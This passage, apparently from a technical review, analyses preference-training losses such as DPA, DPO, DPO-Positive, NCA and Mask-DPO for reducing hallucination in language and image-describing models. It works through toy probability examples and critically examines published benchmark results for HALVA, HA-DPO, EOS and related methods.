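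Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing might also explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. When probability collects on the tokens that were already most likely, the model is less likely to choose one that ends the repetition. That would fit the repetitive caption from the HALVA model trained with a very low KL weight, though Sarkar and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

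More recent papers look for the source of the problem in the training process. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, penalties on rejected responses make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It proposes an optimiser that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the analysis to a form of reinforcement learning and introduces a per-token score that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

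### Raising the correct wording directly

The simplest remedy is to add cross-entropy on the correct wording:

loss = log(1 + p_h / p_c) − λ · log p_c

In the first shirt example, where the pairwise push is 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, "white" stops losing probability once λ is above about 0.07. Once λ is above about 0.21, "black" starts to gain probability, because the two words' vectors partly overlap and moving h towards one also moves it towards the other. Yuan and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. Giving the correct response more weight in the loss makes it easier for that response to gain probability and harder for the rejected one to lose it.

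They propose setting the balance automatically by dividing each response's gradient by its length. In the shirt example, this gives the correct word 1.79 times the weight of the hallucinated one, which is within the range of 1.41 to 2.26 where the probability of "white" rises and that of "black" falls. They also suggest learning which tokens carry the contrast and comparing only those. DPA doesn't need to learn this because its data already marks the altered phrases.

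DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, behaves like DPO while the preferred response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. If the response becomes less likely than that, the method subtracts a penalty from the margin in proportion to the fall in log-probability. The model can therefore improve without being constantly trained to imitate the preferred text. This could be useful with DPA's data, where Gemini wrote the correct text and plain cross-entropy would also teach the model Gemini's style.

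Yuan and colleagues compared these losses on summaries of Reddit posts with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Under plain DPO, the preferred and rejected summaries both became less likely. Under DPO-Positive and three methods that add a term for the preferred response, the preferred summaries consistently became more likely. These results show that the terms work as designed, but not that the summaries became more accurate.

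Chen and colleagues change the loss more fundamentally. DPO and the pairwise loss depend only on the difference between two responses, whereas their noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) scores each response separately against its original probability. Let r = β · log(p / p_ref), where β is a constant, and let σ be the logistic function. For a pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_c) − ½ · [log σ(−r_c) + log σ(−r_h)]

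The terms containing r_c push it in opposite directions and balance at r_c = log 2. When β = 1, this means doubling the correct response's original probability, where possible. The loss therefore sets a target for that probability rather than only rewarding a wider gap.

Chen and colleagues report that NCA prevents the preferred response's likelihood from falling in practice and that it does better than DPO on maths and coding. But NCA doesn't remove the effect of shared weights. At the start of training both values of r are zero, and NCA pushes the correct response up and the incorrect one down with equal force, as DPO does. In the shirt example, "white" would still lose a little probability at first. The upward force on "white" would grow as it fell below its original probability, while the downward force on "black" weakened.

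### The KL term in DPA

DPA has no term that raises the correct phrase directly. It relies on the KL term, computed on a separate set of examples. Sarkar and colleagues print the term as a sum over the tokens of each reference answer:

KL term = Σ p_ref(token j) · [log p_ref(token j) − log p_trained(token j)]

This formula uses only the token that appears at each position, whereas the paper's pseudocode sums over every token in the vocabulary, as KL divergence normally does. In the earlier KL divergence example, training moved "white" from 70.5% to 80.0%. If "white" is the token in the reference answer, the printed formula gives −0.089 and the pseudocode gives +0.029. Minimising the printed formula would push the model to become ever more certain of the reference answer, because the formula amounts to cross-entropy with each token weighted by its original probability. Anyone implementing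 the method should follow the pseudocode, which also fits the description of the term as a restriction on how far the model moves.

The pseudocode sums the divergence over all the tokens of a reference answer and divides only by the number of examples in the batch, whereas the pairwise loss is an average. A weight that works for one set of reference answers could therefore be too strong for a set with much longer ones.

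Sarkar and colleagues use the forward direction of KL, in which the original model's probabilities weight the sum. Reinforcement learning usually uses the reverse direction, weighted by the trained model's probabilities. If the original model was evenly split between two good words and the trained model gives them 99% and 1%, the forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. The forward version heavily penalises the trained model for giving little probability to a word that was likely under the original model, which should help to preserve variety. Sarkar and colleagues also justify the choice by noting that DPA doesn't generate text from the trained model during training. That is a good reason to avoid the usual reverse KL over whole responses, but a token-by-token reverse KL on fixed text would be just as easy to compute.

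A KL term can undo displacement if it is computed on the same context as the pair. Suppose it applied to the three-word example with a weight of 0.4 and training could change h freely. At the lowest total loss, "white" would have 58%, "black" 2% and "red" its original 40%. The first step would still lower "white", because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero until the model changes, but the KL term would then bring "red" back down. But DPA's reference examples are different from its pairs, so the KL term affects the pairs only through shared weights. Training also stops after one pass, well before any such minimum.

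Sarkar and colleagues tested both choices of reference data on the 7-billion-parameter model. "Seen" data comes from LLaVA-1.5's original instruction-tuning set, and "unseen" data is the correct responses from the DPA pairs. They also tried the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 as the reference model instead of a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Set-up | CHAIR, instance (lower is better) | CHAIR, sentence (lower) | AMBER hallucination rate (lower) | AMBER F1 (higher) | MME-Hall (higher) |
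|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.4 | 50.0 | 36.4 | 74.7 | 648.3 |
| Seen data, 7B reference (default) | 11.7 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 83.4 | 665.0 |
| Unseen data, 7B reference | 12.7 | 47.4 | 34.7 | 81.7 | 668.3 |
| Seen data, 13B reference | 12.4 | 45.2 | 34.7 | 80.1 | 640.0 |

Applying the KL term to the correct responses removed most of the improvement in sentence-level CHAIR, even though it should protect the correct phrases most directly. A likely reason is that the term holds the whole distribution in place, so it also counteracts the pairwise loss in contexts where that loss lowers the probability of a hallucinated word. The larger reference model did worse than the default on every measure. Sarkar and colleagues think a copy of the model's own starting point gives a truer estimate of how far it has moved. With a different reference model, the KL term also pushes the weights, from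 the first step, towards predictions that the smaller model may not be able to match.

Sarkar and colleagues chose a weight, α, of 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter HALVA, 0.5 for the 13-billion version and 0.2 for the version built on another model, VILA-1.5. At 0.01, the divergence after training was roughly 1.3 to 1.4, compared with less than about 0.25 at the other settings they plotted. Besides the repetitive caption of the painted house, they show a milder failure at 0.01. When asked for a detailed description of a photograph of a man and a girl, the model left out his tie and her dress, which the model trained at 0.4 mentioned. These are two selected examples, and Sarkar and colleagues say only that such a low weight may occasionally harm the model's writing.

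Sarkar and colleagues tracked MME-Hall scores while varying α. The smaller model did best between 0.3 and 0.4 and behaved like the untrained model above that, while the larger one did best between 0.4 and 0.6. Since they also report MME-Hall as a result, those scores are probably slightly inflated. The best α also depends on the test. On POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether objects are present, the default weights gave F1 scores of 84.8 and 84.9 for the two LLaVA-based models, below the 85.9 that both had before training. They reached 87.1 and 87.9 only by lowering α to 0.005, half the weight that produced the repetitive caption. POPE's one-word answers wouldn't reveal that kind of damage.

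## Direct Preference Optimization over whole responses, and versions restricted to the wrong words

DPA uses one term to widen the margin and another to limit how far the model moves. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does both with one logistic loss on whole responses. Several rival methods for image-and-text models, including HA-DPO and RLAIF-V, build on DPO.

### From a reward to a loss

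Suppose every response y to a prompt has a reward r(y), a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning looks for the probabilities p that maximise

average reward − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

where the sum covers every possible response. The sum is the reverse KL divergence, and β is the price of moving away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

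Z is the sum of p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why p* is the best choice, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p*(y) )

The first part doesn't depend on p. The second part subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*.

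Suppose a model can write only three captions, with probabilities of 50% for "white shirt", 30% for "black dress" and 20% for "red coat". The first is accurate and has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0. With β at 0.5, the best probabilities are 88%, 7% and 5%. With β at 0.1, the accurate caption has more than 99.99%.

A real model can write far too many texts for anyone to compute Z, and nobody knows the true rewards. DPO avoids both problems by rearranging the solution:

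r(y) = β · log( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the correct response beats the hallucinated one depends only on r_c − r_h. Both responses belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z, which cancels in the subtraction. In the caption example, the log-ratio is 0.566 for "white shirt" and −1.434 for "black dress". The difference is 2, and multiplying it by β gives 1, the difference in reward.

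DPO then puts the model being trained in the place of p* and minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p_c / p_ref,c) − log(p_h / p_ref,h) ] )

where σ is the logistic function. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, set out this derivation before extending it to single tokens. If β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability, DPO is simply the pairwise loss applied to whole responses.

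### What DPO does without

DPO fine-tunes a model without training a separate reward model to score responses. The log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model serves as the reward. The trained model learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't have to generate any text during training.

DPO still needs a judge to decide which response in each pair is better, often a reward model. Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the best and the worst. For hallucinations, the judge might be a person, an object detector or a model that checks facts. DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities for every response, whereas the pairwise loss needs no reference model unless it includes a KL term.

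The KL penalty in the derivation is also weaker in practice than it looks. The loss depends only on the two responses in each pair, so it doesn't directly measure the effect on other text. If the same response always wins, a larger margin always lowers the loss, as with the pairwise loss. Good results from DPO depend on stopping early, as Zhu and colleagues showed by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct until the loss converged. The untrained model won 30.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality. DPO with its usual settings raised this to 41.7%, but DPO trained to convergence scored only 30.7%. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, the converged model scored 17.9%, below the untrained model's 21.4%.

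The reference model changes what the loss teaches, too. When correct words come from a distribution P and hallucinated words independently from Q, the pairwise loss leads to probabilities proportional to P/Q. The same argument applied to DPO gives

p proportional to p_ref · (P/Q)^(1/β)

If the hallucinated words come from the reference model itself, Q equals p_ref, and setting β to 1 gives exactly P. The reference model therefore corrects for the hallucinated words as noise-contrastive estimation corrects for its noise. But researchers usually choose a much smaller β. People call the off-white shirt in the example white 60% of the time, but a β of 0.1 would make the model call it white 99.9% of the time.

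### How strongly each pair counts

Let m be β times the difference between the two log-ratios. The gradient of DPO's loss is

−β · σ(−m) · [ gradient of log p_c − gradient of log p_h ]

When training starts, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so m is zero and the weight on the bracketed term is β/2 for every pair. The pairwise loss has the same bracketed term, but its weight starts at p_h / (p_c + p_h).

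| p_c at the start | p_h at the start | Pairwise weight | DPO weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Gu and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues both use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so the differences in weight between pairs matter more than the overall size of the weights. The pairwise loss gives the first pair about 30 times the weight of the last, while DPO gives the same weight to a pair the model gets badly wrong as to one it already gets right.

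Later in training, DPO's weight depends on how far the margin has moved rather than on its current value. Suppose the margin in the first row rises by 2, from −4.5 to −2.5. The model still gives the hallucinated word about 12 times the probability of the correct one, and the pairwise weight is still 0.92. DPO's weight would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 with β at 1, but it hardly falls with a small β. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, tried three values of β for DPO and selected 0.01. At that value, the margin between two responses must widen by 110 before the weight halves.

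It isn't obvious which weighting is better for reducing hallucinations. The pairwise loss gives little weight to planted errors that the model would never make, but it can weight mislabelled pairs heavily, whereas DPO gives those pairs no extra weight at the start of training.

### What a whole-response loss does to one edited sentence

The table compares the start of the skateboarding caption, "A young man in a white shirt", with its hallucinated version, "A young woman in a black dress". It gives invented probabilities before and after some DPO training. The last column is each word's contribution to the difference between the two log-ratios.

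| Word | In the correct text | In the hallucinated text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0 |
| young | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0 |
| man / woman | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.20 |
| in | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.29 |
| a | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.15 |
| white / black | 0.40 → 0.44 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.20 |
| shirt / dress | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.20 |

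"A" and "young" always cancel because they follow the same text in both versions. "In" and "a" also appear in both versions, but they follow "man" in one and "woman" in the other, so their probabilities can diverge. Here they account for 42% of the total of 1.04. The model has lowered its loss partly by making "in" less likely after "A young woman", which doesn't improve accuracy and could make captions of real young women worse.

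Progress on the unchanged words also weakens the training signal on the altered ones. With β at 1, DPO's weight would now be 0.26. If the loss counted only the altered words, the total would be 0.60 and the weight 0.35. With β at 0.1, the two weights would be nearly the same after dividing each by β.

The full caption has 16 words in each version. Eight are unchanged, and six of those come after the first difference. DPA's longer texts probably have a larger share of unchanged words. Its short descriptions average 42 words and 6.9 altered phrases, so even if every altered phrase had two words, two thirds of the text would be the same in both versions.

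With sampled responses, DPO can lower the probability of whole sentences that are true. Consider a question from the test set of Gu and colleagues, "What is a hei-tiki?" Suppose the rejected answer correctly says that it is a traditional Māori pendant, then adds four more true sentences and one false one. DPO gives all six sentences the same weight, so most of the downward pressure falls on true statements. The preferred answer offsets some of this if it makes the same true statements in similar words, but sampled answers often contain different facts, in which case nothing offsets it. DPO also raises the probability of any false sentences in the preferred answer.

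### More weight for corrected segments

*RLHF-V* (2023) starts from the model's own responses with human corrections. Its loss, dense direct preference optimization, keeps DPO's comparison but scores each response as a weighted combination of its segments, with more weight on those that people corrected. The simplest score of this kind would be

score = Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens)

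with γ above 1. In the example above, γ at 5 would reduce the share of the margin that comes from "in" and "a" from 42% to 13%. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and giving the unchanged tokens no weight would restrict the loss to the corrections.

Keeping some weight on the unchanged text leaves in some of the noise, but it may help where an error affects words that the annotator didn't mark. *RLHF-V* reports that this weighting makes better use of the detailed human feedback and leads to more trustworthy responses.

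### Sentence masks in Mask-DPO

Gu and colleagues remove the unwanted sentences from the score altogether:

M_c = Σ log( p / p_ref ) over the correct sentences of the preferred answer

M_h = Σ log( p / p_ref ) over the false sentences of the rejected answer

loss = −log σ( β · M_c − β · M_h )

The skipped sentences are still part of the context for the later ones. The loss doesn't directly raise or lower their probabilities, but updates to shared weights can still change them.

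The training set has 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. For each question, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ANAH-v2 labelled each sentence as no facts, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. The first two labels count as correct and the last two as false. The researchers then paired the most and least accurate answers, and removed pairs in which the preferred answer had no correct sentences or the rejected answer had no false sentences.

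To measure the effect of the mask, they also trained the same model with plain DPO on the same pairs. The test set has 177 questions on topics outside the training set.

| Training | ANAH-v2, share correct | FActScore | Correct sentences | False sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 461 | 476 |
| Plain DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% | 447 | 206 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 548 | 161 |

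Plain DPO accounts for about two thirds of the gain on both measures, and the mask adds the rest. The masked model wrote more sentences than the plain DPO model, and more correct ones, so its advantage doesn't come from shorter answers.

ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and judged the results, so its scores may be inflated. It also counts sentences without facts as correct, so a model can raise its share of correct sentences by adding filler. The trained model's published answer about the hei-tiki includes two such sentences, one of them expressing hope that the explanation helped. FActScore doesn't have this weakness, and by that measure the mask's advantage over plain DPO is 2.1 points instead of 9.1. Gu and colleagues used the same settings for both losses, so plain DPO might have done better with its own settings.

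The loss penalises every word of a sentence even if only the date is wrong. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but had no annotator that could provide them. Unlike DPA's phrases, the sentences in a pair of responses also don't correspond to each other. The correct sentences might be about what a hei-tiki looks like and the false ones about who wore it, in which case the margin doesn't compare two claims about the same point.

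### How far the improvement carries over

Gu and colleagues also tested the trained model on 183 requests for biographies, a task that was not in the training data. FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, close to the 40.5% of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Much of the gain came from the model stating fewer facts. False facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues give no biography score for plain DPO on the same pairs. The nearest comparison is FactTune, which applies whole-response DPO to pairs ranked by FActScore. It scored 38.0% with 15.9 correct facts per biography, so it is unclear whether the mask has an advantage on this task.

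In another test, Gu and colleagues split the training topics into a half closer to the test topics and a half further away, and trained on each separately. When they measured closeness with Llama's own internal representations, the nearer half gave 73.4% and the further half 68.9%. The gap was only 0.9 points with another company's representations, and about 0.5 with random halves. InternLM2-7B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. They suggest that a model stores topics in a network of its own, and that correcting one topic also corrects its neighbours.

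Gu and colleagues also argue that training changed the model's knowledge, not just which answers it tends to give. If it changed only the tendencies, the two models should score equally when many answers are sampled from each and only the best is kept. With one answer per question, the untrained model scored 47.8% and the trained one 70.7%. With the best of 256 answers, they scored 81.0% and 94.1%. Gu and colleagues say the gap doesn't gradually close, but it shrinks from 22.9 points to 13.1. The trained model's remaining advantage fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the trained model makes vaguer statements, which are easier to get right. For example, after training, the model answered that the exact purpose of the hei-tiki pendant is not well documented, while the reference document calls it a fertility symbol.

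The effects on other abilities were mixed. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 47.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and rose from 26.8% to 31.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Token weights without labels for truth

Other researchers have changed the weights of individual tokens without labelling any of them as true or false. Zhu and colleagues first train a model with ordinary DPO, then use it to set the weights for a second round of training. For each token they compute

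r̂ = β · log( p_DPO / p_ref )

and multiply the token's log-ratio in the new loss by 1 + α · r̂ in the preferred response or 1 − α · r̂ in the rejected one. If the first round made a token in the preferred response twice as likely, its weight with α at 0.5 and β at 0.1 would be about 1.03. If the first round made it half as likely, the weight would be about 0.97. By this formula the change is gentle compared with a mask, which sets some weights to zero.

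Rewarding each token separately also complicates DPO's derivation. Each context then has its own normaliser, and the two responses pass through different contexts, so the normalisers no longer cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop them because adding a constant inside the logistic function doesn't change the direction that improves a given pair. But across many pairs, the constants affect how much each pair counts, so dropping them can change the best solution for the whole set.

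On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs ranked by a reward model called PairRM, Zhu and colleagues' method won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.7% for DPO. On Arena-Hard it won 34.3%, against 30.4%. Unlike DPO, it kept these scores when training continued until the loss converged. Zhu and colleagues did not measure hallucination. They say their evaluation "concentrates on helpfulness", but they believe honesty would benefit too. The token weights come from a model already trained with DPO, so if that model learned to favour a confident false statement, training with those weights would reinforce it.

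Saini and colleagues use a simpler rule: they count the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and give zero weight to every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. This excludes about 50 types, mostly punctuation, formatting marks and words such as "the", "in" and "is". In one human preference dataset, 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between preferred and rejected responses. The rule would give zero weight to "in" and "a" in the edited caption above without requiring anyone to mark the altered phrases.

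Masking the 50 most frequent types raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4% to 53.1%, while masking 50 random types gave 50.2%. Masking the 25 most frequent types gave 48.2%, worse than no mask, and masking the 100 most frequent gave 42.7%. It is unclear why masking 50 types would help when masking 25 hurts. If the researchers chose the threshold using these scores, the reported gain is probably too high.

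Saini and colleagues did not measure hallucination either, and their mask could be a poor fit for it because frequent tokens can carry facts. In their analysis of the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, the masked token types include the digits 0 to 5, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. A loss with this mask would leave out the digit that distinguishes 1943 from 1945.

### Whether local feedback is better

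Sarkar and colleagues argue that local feedback suits hallucination because a reader can point to the wrong word, such as "toothpick" for the picture of cutlery. It is much harder to say which word makes a response unhelpful. Tests of how token weights affect general helpfulness are therefore weak evidence about hallucination, whatever their results.

The cleanest evidence for local feedback is the comparison between Mask-DPO and plain DPO, because Gu and colleagues kept the pairs fixed and changed only which sentences entered the loss. But other choices in the same study mattered at least as much. Sampling the training answers at a temperature of 0.25, which makes them less varied, lowered Mask-DPO's score from 77.5% to 65.3%. FactTune scored 11.6 points below plain DPO, and most of that gap seems to come from ranking the answers with FActScore instead of ANAH-v2.

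Token-level feedback also depends on choosing the right tokens. Gu and colleagues tried SePO, which trains only on tokens selected using another model's estimates of their reward. It scored 58.5%, ten points below plain DPO. They suggest this may be because the model choosing the tokens had not been trained for their task. TDPO, which adds control of the KL divergence at each token, scored 71.0%. DPO-Positive, designed to limit likelihood displacement, scored 67.1%, so limiting displacement alone didn't improve on plain DPO here.

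Sarkar and colleagues also kept the pairs fixed in the appendix comparison that gave the CHAIR scores mentioned earlier. They trained a model with HA-DPO's loss on their own planted errors, after tuning β and the learning rate.

| Training on DPA's pairs | CHAIR, instance (lower is better) | AMBER F1 (higher) | MME-Hall (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 74.7 | 648.3 |
| HA-DPO's whole-response loss | 14.6 | 77.7 | 631.7 |
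| DPA | 11.7 | 83.4 | 665.0 |

DPA is clearly better on these pairs, but the two losses differ in more than the words they cover. DPA has no reference model in its pairwise term, so it gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong. It also averages over phrases and has a KL term on extra examples from LLaVA-1.5's original training data. Any of these could account for part of DPA's advantage.

The AMBER F1 scores come from yes/no questions, and the training pairs most like them have one-word answers. For a one-word answer, the altered phrase is the whole response, so restricting the loss to that phrase changes nothing. The 5.7-point gap must therefore have another source, which could include the effect of the longer descriptions on the same weights. DPO sums the gradients of all tokens in a response, so a 71-word description can easily outweigh a one-word answer, whereas DPA's published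 formula averages within each response first.

The data and the loss also seem to interact. HA-DPO's loss gave a CHAIR score of 11.0 with its own rewritten responses, slightly better than DPA's 11.7 and much better than the 14.6 it gave with DPA's pairs. A fairer test would keep DPO's reference model and β, train on DPA's pairs, and sum the log-ratios over the altered phrases in one run and over all the words in another. Adding DPA's KL term to both runs would show whether that term matters more than which words the loss covers.

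Comparisons between finished methods can't show whether marking the wrong words helps, because the methods differ in both data and loss. HALVA, which uses local feedback, has a better AMBER F1 than HA-DPO. But in Nam and Jeong's comparison, it had a much higher AMBER hallucination rate than RLAIF-V, which uses whole-response DPO on the model's own responses. The source of the pairs could easily have a larger effect than marking the wrong words.

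Some errors also have no correct phrase to replace them. LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of a parked aeroplane and added three sentences about people who weren't there, calling them likely airport staff or passengers. It should have left those sentences out, but a loss on swapped phrases can't directly train the model to do that. HALVA did leave them out, so training on swaps can still help with such errors, presumably through shared weights. Mask-DPO could penalise all three sentences directly, because it doesn't need a matching phrase in the preferred answer.

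## Measured effects in models that describe images

Sarkar and colleagues trained three HALVA models. Two start from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, and the third starts from VILA-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes slightly higher-resolution images. Training adjusted only LoRA matrices in the language model and left the image encoder frozen, so any gain must come from better use of the same visual features. On four A100 processors, the single 342-step pass through the data took 1.5 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3 hours for each of the larger ones.

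Each cell below gives the base model's score, then HALVA's.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | VILA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, sentence (lower is better) | 50.0 → 41.4 | 47.2 → 45.4 | 33.0 → 30.0 |
| CHAIR, instance (lower) | 15.4 → 11.7 | 13.0 → 12.8 | 9.2 → 8.4 |
| Average description length in the CHAIR test | 100.6 → 92.2 | 100.9 → 98.0 | 183.4 → 182.6 |
| AMBER hallucination rate (lower) | 36.4 → 32.2 | 30.5 → 30.4 | 56.1 → 54.2 |
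| AMBER coverage (higher) | 51.0 → 53.0 | 51.9 → 52.6 | 63.3 → 63.9 |
| AMBER F1 (higher) | 74.7 → 83.4 | 73.1 → 86.5 | 82.2 → 87.9 |
| MME-Hall (higher) | 648.3 → 665.0 | 643.3 → 675.0 | 688.3 → 691.7 |
| MMHal-Bench score (higher) | 2.11 → 2.25 | 2.37 → 2.58 | 2.58 → 2.58 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower) | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.45 |
| HallusionBench accuracy (higher) | 47.1 → 49.0 | 46.5 → 49.1 | 55.4 → 56.6 |

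### Larger gains on questions than in descriptions

The largest improvements were on AMBER's yes/no questions, where F1 rose by 5.7 to 13.4 points. Only the smallest model clearly improved at free description. The 7-billion-parameter HALVA described about 43 more of the 500 CHAIR images without errors than its base model did, and about 42 more of AMBER's 1,004 images. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the differences were nine CHAIR images and one AMBER image.

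The smallest model's descriptions also became 8% shorter, which could explain some of its fall in sentence-level CHAIR, but probably not all of it, because AMBER coverage rose by two points.

Sarkar and colleagues count a difference as statistically significant if it is larger than

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the better model's score as a proportion and n is the number of test items. By this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model improved significantly on sentence-level CHAIR, the AMBER hallucination rate and AMBER F1. The two larger models improved significantly only on AMBER F1. No gain on MME-Hall, MMHal-Bench or HallusionBench passes the test for any of the three.

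The rule treats the weaker model's score as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both scores raises the threshold for the AMBER hallucination rate from 2.9 to 4.1 points, so the smallest model's 4.2-point gain only just passes. Comparing the two models image by image would probably be a more sensitive test. None of these methods accounts for variation between training runs, because Sarkar and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each model rather than three training runs.

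AMBER's questions fall into three types, and HALVA did not improve on all of them:

| AMBER F1 | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | VILA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an object exist? | 83.3 → 93.3 | 78.5 → 92.6 | 87.5 → 93.9 |
| Does it have an attribute? | 64.6 → 77.1 | 70.2 → 81.4 | 77.8 → 82.6 |
| Do two objects stand in a relation? | 65.6 → 63.1 | 45.0 → 73.5 | 66.7 → 75.9 |

Some of this gain probably comes from the models answering "no" more often. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" when asked whether a cloud was white and, in a separate trial, whether the same cloud was black, while HALVA answered both questions correctly. On HallusionBench, the excess of "yes" answers fell from 0.31 to 0.17 for the smallest model, from 0.38 to 0.20 for the larger LLaVA and from 0.19 to 0.02 for VILA. Answering "no" more often raises the AMBER score for existence, where "no" is always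 correct. The yes/no training pairs, which may account for much of the F1 gain, could easily cause this shift. On POPE, where half of the correct answers are "yes", HALVA with its default settings scored slightly below its base models.

HallusionBench provides some evidence that the models got better at reading images. When the versions of an image have different answers, a model can't score on question-pair accuracy just by saying "no" more often. This measure rose from 10.7% to 13.9% for the smallest model and from 8.8% to 13.9% for the larger LLaVA. However, the trained models still fail about six in seven of these questions.

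MME-Hall also balances its "yes" and "no" answers. The smallest model's gain on it came mostly from counting, where its score rose from 155 to 165 out of 200. Its existence score stayed at 190, which left little room to improve.

AMBER F1 is a poor measure of a model's overall ability. The larger LLaVA-based HALVA nearly matches GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 image-reading model, on F1 (86.5 against 87.4) and on AMBER hallucination rate. But GPT-4V covers 67.1% of the objects in an image, compared with HALVA's 52.6%, and scores 65.3% on HallusionBench, compared with 49.1%.

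### HA-DPO and EOS

HA-DPO applies whole-response DPO to descriptions that an AI model has rewritten. EOS (Yue et al., 2024) is named after the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces when it stops writing. Ordinary cross-entropy lowers the probability of every token except the correct one, so at each position before the end of a training text it makes the model less likely to stop. EOS leaves the end token out of the loss at those positions. The model can then stop before it reaches the later sentences of a description, which tend to contain more errors.

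Sarkar and colleagues compared both methods with HALVA on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The last five rows are tests of general ability. VQAv2 has questions about photographs and TextVQA about writing in images, MM-Vet tests a mix of skills, and LLaVA-Bench requires open-ended answers.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 7B | HA-DPO | EOS | HALVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, sentence (lower is better) | 50.0 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
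| Average description length | 100.6 | 91.0 | 79.7 | 92.2 |
| AMBER hallucination rate (lower) | 36.4 | 30.9 | 22.7 | 32.2 |
| AMBER coverage (higher) | 51.0 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| AMBER F1 (higher) | 74.7 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 83.4 |
| MME-Hall (higher) | 648.3 | 618.3 | 606.7 | 665.0 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower) | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| VQAv2 (higher) | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
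| TextVQA (higher) | 58.3 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 58.2 |
| MM-Vet (higher) | 31.1 | 30.7 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench (higher) | 65.4 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| MME (higher) | 1510.7 | 1502.6 | 1424.4 | 1527.0 |

Both rival methods hallucinate less than HALVA in free-form descriptions, on CHAIR and AMBER. However, their descriptions cover fewer objects than the original model's, while HALVA's cover more. HALVA does better at answering questions and preserving the model's existing abilities.

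Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, found the same weakness in EOS on other training data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5 7B on about 23,000 detailed descriptions, EOS cut sentence-level CHAIR from 54.2 to 30.2. But the average description length also fell, from 102 to 63, and the share of true objects mentioned fell from 78.3% to 69.2%. With PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 76.3% to 56.1%. But with Bunny, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes much longer descriptions, EOS lowered CHAIR from 44.4 to 40.8 without reducing the share of true objects mentioned.

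The drops in general ability are mostly small. Under Sarkar and colleagues' rule, HA-DPO and EOS both significantly lower scores on VQAv2 and TextVQA, and EOS also significantly lowers scores on MME. The drop on VQAv2 is only 0.9 points, but the test has 107,394 questions, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. HA-DPO's drop on TextVQA exceeds the rule's threshold for significance by about 0.1 points, and would not be significant if the rule allowed for error in both scores.

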